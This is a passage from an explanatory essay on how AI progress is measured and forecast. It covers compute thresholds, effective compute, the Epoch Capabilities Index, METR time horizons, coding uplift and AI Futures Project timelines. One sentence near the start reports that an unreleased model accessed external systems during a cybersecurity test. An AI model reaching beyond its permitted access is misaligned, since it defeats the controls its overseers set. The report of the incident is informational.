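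OpenAI has also organised its policy around abilities. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of capability, one of which is biology and chemistry. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives one reason a trigger based on training compute had become less suitable: advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". OpenAI built automated evaluations that could run at that pace.

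In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, while publishing a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the new document depends on compute thresholds set in law. By August OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

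### Physical FLOP alone

Legal thresholds, such as the 1e25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, count the operations that computers actually perform. A reader asked Larsen why companies don't do the same, since the number of operations a training run used is a simple matter of fact. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives two practical reasons for this approach. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer who cuts it to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a less capable model.

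But an operation count doesn't change when methods improve. Larsen answered that after a large algorithmic improvement, two models trained with the same physical compute could differ greatly in ability, and that thresholds should track risk as closely as possible. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an ability that takes 1e25 FLOP today will take about 1.2e23 FLOP in four years, far below the European threshold.

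Regulators can instead let the threshold rise with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers a rule that covers every model whose training compute is within one order of magnitude of the largest run to date. Its median forecast is that the rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but the threshold would no longer correspond to a particular level of ability.

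Physical FLOP also leave out the compute that models use after training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models now keep improving as they use more compute on a task, well beyond the most they used on any one task in training. The ability of such a model depends partly on how much compute the user gives it.

Forecasters still need physical FLOP, because they are the only part of the calculation that anyone can measure directly.

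### A fuller specification or a later base year

The most conservative repair is to keep the unit and state everything it depends on. Instead of "1e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms", a forecaster could estimate how much training compute a model would need to complete half of a fixed set of day-long software tasks, if it were trained with a named 2020 recipe, a named dataset and a stated rule for scaling them up. The forecaster would also have to limit how much compute the model may use per task. Different forecasters' estimates would then refer to the same quantity, and a developer with enough money could test them.

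Even forecasters who know that the multiplier depends on the task tend to merge the results into one number. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland, who leads much of the AI Futures Project's forecasting, finds gains of roughly 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year on text prediction and general knowledge tests, and more than tenfold on mathematics and coding, but his overall best guess is a single figure of about 6.3-fold. A full specification of the unit would give a separate rate for each type of task.

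But transformative AI isn't a fixed set of tasks. A forecaster who specifies the unit completely gets a clear statement about a benchmark, and then has to argue that the benchmark is relevant to the economy. Epoch AI's interactive model makes this step an explicit assumption. It multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by a "domain transfer multiplier", which users can change to assume faster or slower progress on transformative tasks than on the measured ones. Nobody can measure the right value yet.

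A more recent base year makes the comparison easier to test. Researchers still have the code, data and staff from last year, and last year's methods can nearly reach this year's performance. The multiplier also restarts at 1 in the new base year, so an error in its growth rate has less time to compound.

Frequent updating also limits the effect of scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. The largest training run doesn't grow much in that time, so the growing advantage of older inventions adds little to the measured gain.

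The drawback is that multiplying a chain of short comparisons doesn't give the same result as one long comparison. Suppose a method cuts the compute needed tenfold at 1e20 FLOP and a hundredfold at 1e25. A company that adopts it at 1e20 FLOP records a gain of ten. If the company then compares each new run only with last year's methods, which already include this one, it never records the other factor of ten. The product of the yearly gains is a reasonable measure of new ideas, but it doesn't give the compute that the original methods would have needed. A forecaster therefore can't use it to convert a requirement that Cotra stated in 2020 FLOP, and has to estimate the requirement again for current methods.

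### A capability index

With a capability index, forecasters can track ability without first converting it into compute. The underlying model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in December 2025, gives every AI model a capability $C_m$ and every benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

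$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

The researchers fitted these quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few benchmarks can compare very old and very new models, because the old ones score near zero on hard tests and the new ones score near 100% on easy tests. The fit links the two groups through intermediate models that were tested on both kinds of benchmark.

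The S-shaped curve also shows a flaw in Larsen's 5 percent rule. On this model, going from 90 to 95 percent on a benchmark takes nearly four times as much added capability as going from 50 to 55 percent. A developer who tests after every five-point gain would therefore test less and less often, relative to real progress, as scores approached 100 percent. Testing after equal gains on the index would avoid this problem.

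Compute enters only afterwards, when the researchers want to measure algorithmic progress. They assume that

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b,$$

where $F_m$ is training compute, $k$ is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods (a different $b$ from the benchmark label above). They estimate $k$ from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, then hold it fixed and calculate $b$ for every other model. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. With their central values of 0.297 for $\Delta b$ and 0.168 for $k$, that is about sixfold a year.

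Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each, and their values of $k$ were quite different. The last column below shows the 1.05-unit distance on the index between GPT-4 and GPT-5, converted into effective compute using each value.

| Family used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Yearly saving from better methods | GPT-4 to GPT-5 in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
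| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | about 340-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | about 190-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | about 6,300-fold |

The measured improvement in ability is the same in every row, and the rows differ only in how they convert it into FLOP. That is a good reason to leave it unconverted when the question is how fast AI is improving.

The researchers warn that better methods might also change $k$, but they didn't have enough data to test this. If $k$ does change, the index is unaffected, but its points no longer convert to compute at a single rate.

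An index has its own limitations. Its zero point and units are arbitrary, so a score of 3 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of familiar models. It also reduces each model to a single number, although models have different strengths. For example, Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fall short on one that involved images. Because the index is built from benchmarks, it shares their bias towards mathematics and reasoning, and a model's score can rise when developers train for the tests.

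Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates with new results and reports on a rescaled range. The ECI is close to the chess rating for AI that Kosoy said a forecaster would need, though it rates performance only on benchmarks. A forecaster can extrapolate it without knowing about 2020 methods, but still has to decide what score transformative AI would get.

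### Task length

The length of tasks that AI can complete is easier to interpret than an index score. METR's time horizon is stated in human working time, so readers have some idea what a model with a one-day horizon could do for a software company. The measure also requires no estimate of training compute, which companies often keep secret, and it agrees fairly well with the capability index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, which accounts for 85 percent of the variation.

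The AI Futures Project built its December 2025 forecast on this measure. The forecast's first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. To predict when it will arrive, the forecasters need to know what time horizon such an AI would have, and they're very unsure. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wonders whether a time horizon of one month at 80 percent reliability would be enough, or whether it would need to be 100 years.

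He later settled on a median of three years. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he then cut it to one year because a new Claude model had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he believed at the time, that change brings the milestone forward by a little over six months.

The shape of the trend matters more. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, so the forecasters expect each doubling to come faster than the last. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, assuming a steady exponential instead delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. A sufficiently good AI would reach an infinite time horizon on an ordinary date, whereas an infinite compute requirement in base-year FLOP means that the old methods never succeed.

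Time horizons are also becoming hard to measure. METR has to pay people to do the tasks for comparison, and this gets more expensive as the tasks get longer. Kokotajlo feared that by 2027 METR would have more or less given up.

### How the AI Futures Project uses effective compute

Larsen said that conversations with Lifland had inspired most of his case against effective compute. Lifland then helped build the AI Futures Model, which uses effective compute as its main measure of AI ability and, like Davidson's model, calculates it by multiplying training compute by software efficiency. In this model, effective compute is the training compute needed to match the best models of some future date using the present-day training process.

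The base year is therefore the present, and it moves forward when the forecasters update their model. This definition still includes the old counterfactual, but the forecast depends on it less, because the forecasters extrapolate the requirement from what today's AI models can do instead of estimating it from the brain.

With the August 2026 version of the model, the website also began showing results in ECI by default instead of effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which introduces new ways to estimate the requirement, gives two reasons for this change. Effective compute can't be defined without a capability metric to determine when two models are equally good, and the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

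The mathematics underneath stayed almost the same. Let $E$ be effective compute, $E_0$ its value in August 2026, and $G$ the factor by which it was then growing each year. The best models scored 161 at the time, and the score was rising by 15 points a year. The model sets

$$\text{ECI} = 161 + \frac{15}{\log_{10} G}\,\log_{10}\frac{E}{E_0}.$$

An ECI score in the model is thus effective compute on a different scale. The formula assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. The Rosetta Stone researchers couldn't test this assumption about $k$.

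This hardly matters for a simple extrapolation, because a forecaster can extend the 15 points a year without knowing $G$. It matters when the inputs change. Suppose physical compute has been growing 3.6-fold a year and then stops growing. Ignoring the effect on research, ECI growth falls from 15 points a year to about 7 if methods improve threefold a year, but only to about 10 if they improve tenfold. The forecaster therefore needs the compute multiplier again, and the doubts about how to measure it remain.

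The counterfactual also becomes more speculative the further ahead the forecast goes. We can reasonably estimate how much compute today's training process would need to match next year's AI models. But the forecast continues to superintelligence, which is far beyond the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, and today's process may be unable to produce that with any amount of compute.

Because of the trouble with time horizons, the forecasters now prefer to estimate the requirement from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A simplified version of their method doesn't use compute as an input. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings and gives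 a date of May 2028.

This measure is much closer to what the forecast is about, but its starting value is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. With the same doubling time, the forecast date would be spring 2030 for a starting value of 1.04 and autumn 2027 for a value of 4.

An economic model gives another reason to avoid a single scale. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli separates improvements that let AI do more kinds of research task from improvements that let it do the same tasks with less compute. In his model, AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed supply of compute only if both kinds of improvement come fast enough, and neither can make up for a shortfall in the other. Effective compute adds the two together, so forecasts with the same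 total could have very different consequences.

By November the AI Futures Project was using several measures side by side. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. They calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup. Even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4 percent chance. They then estimated when an AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers. Simple extrapolations of research skill, self-reported productivity and automation gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The full model, which still uses effective compute, gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup.
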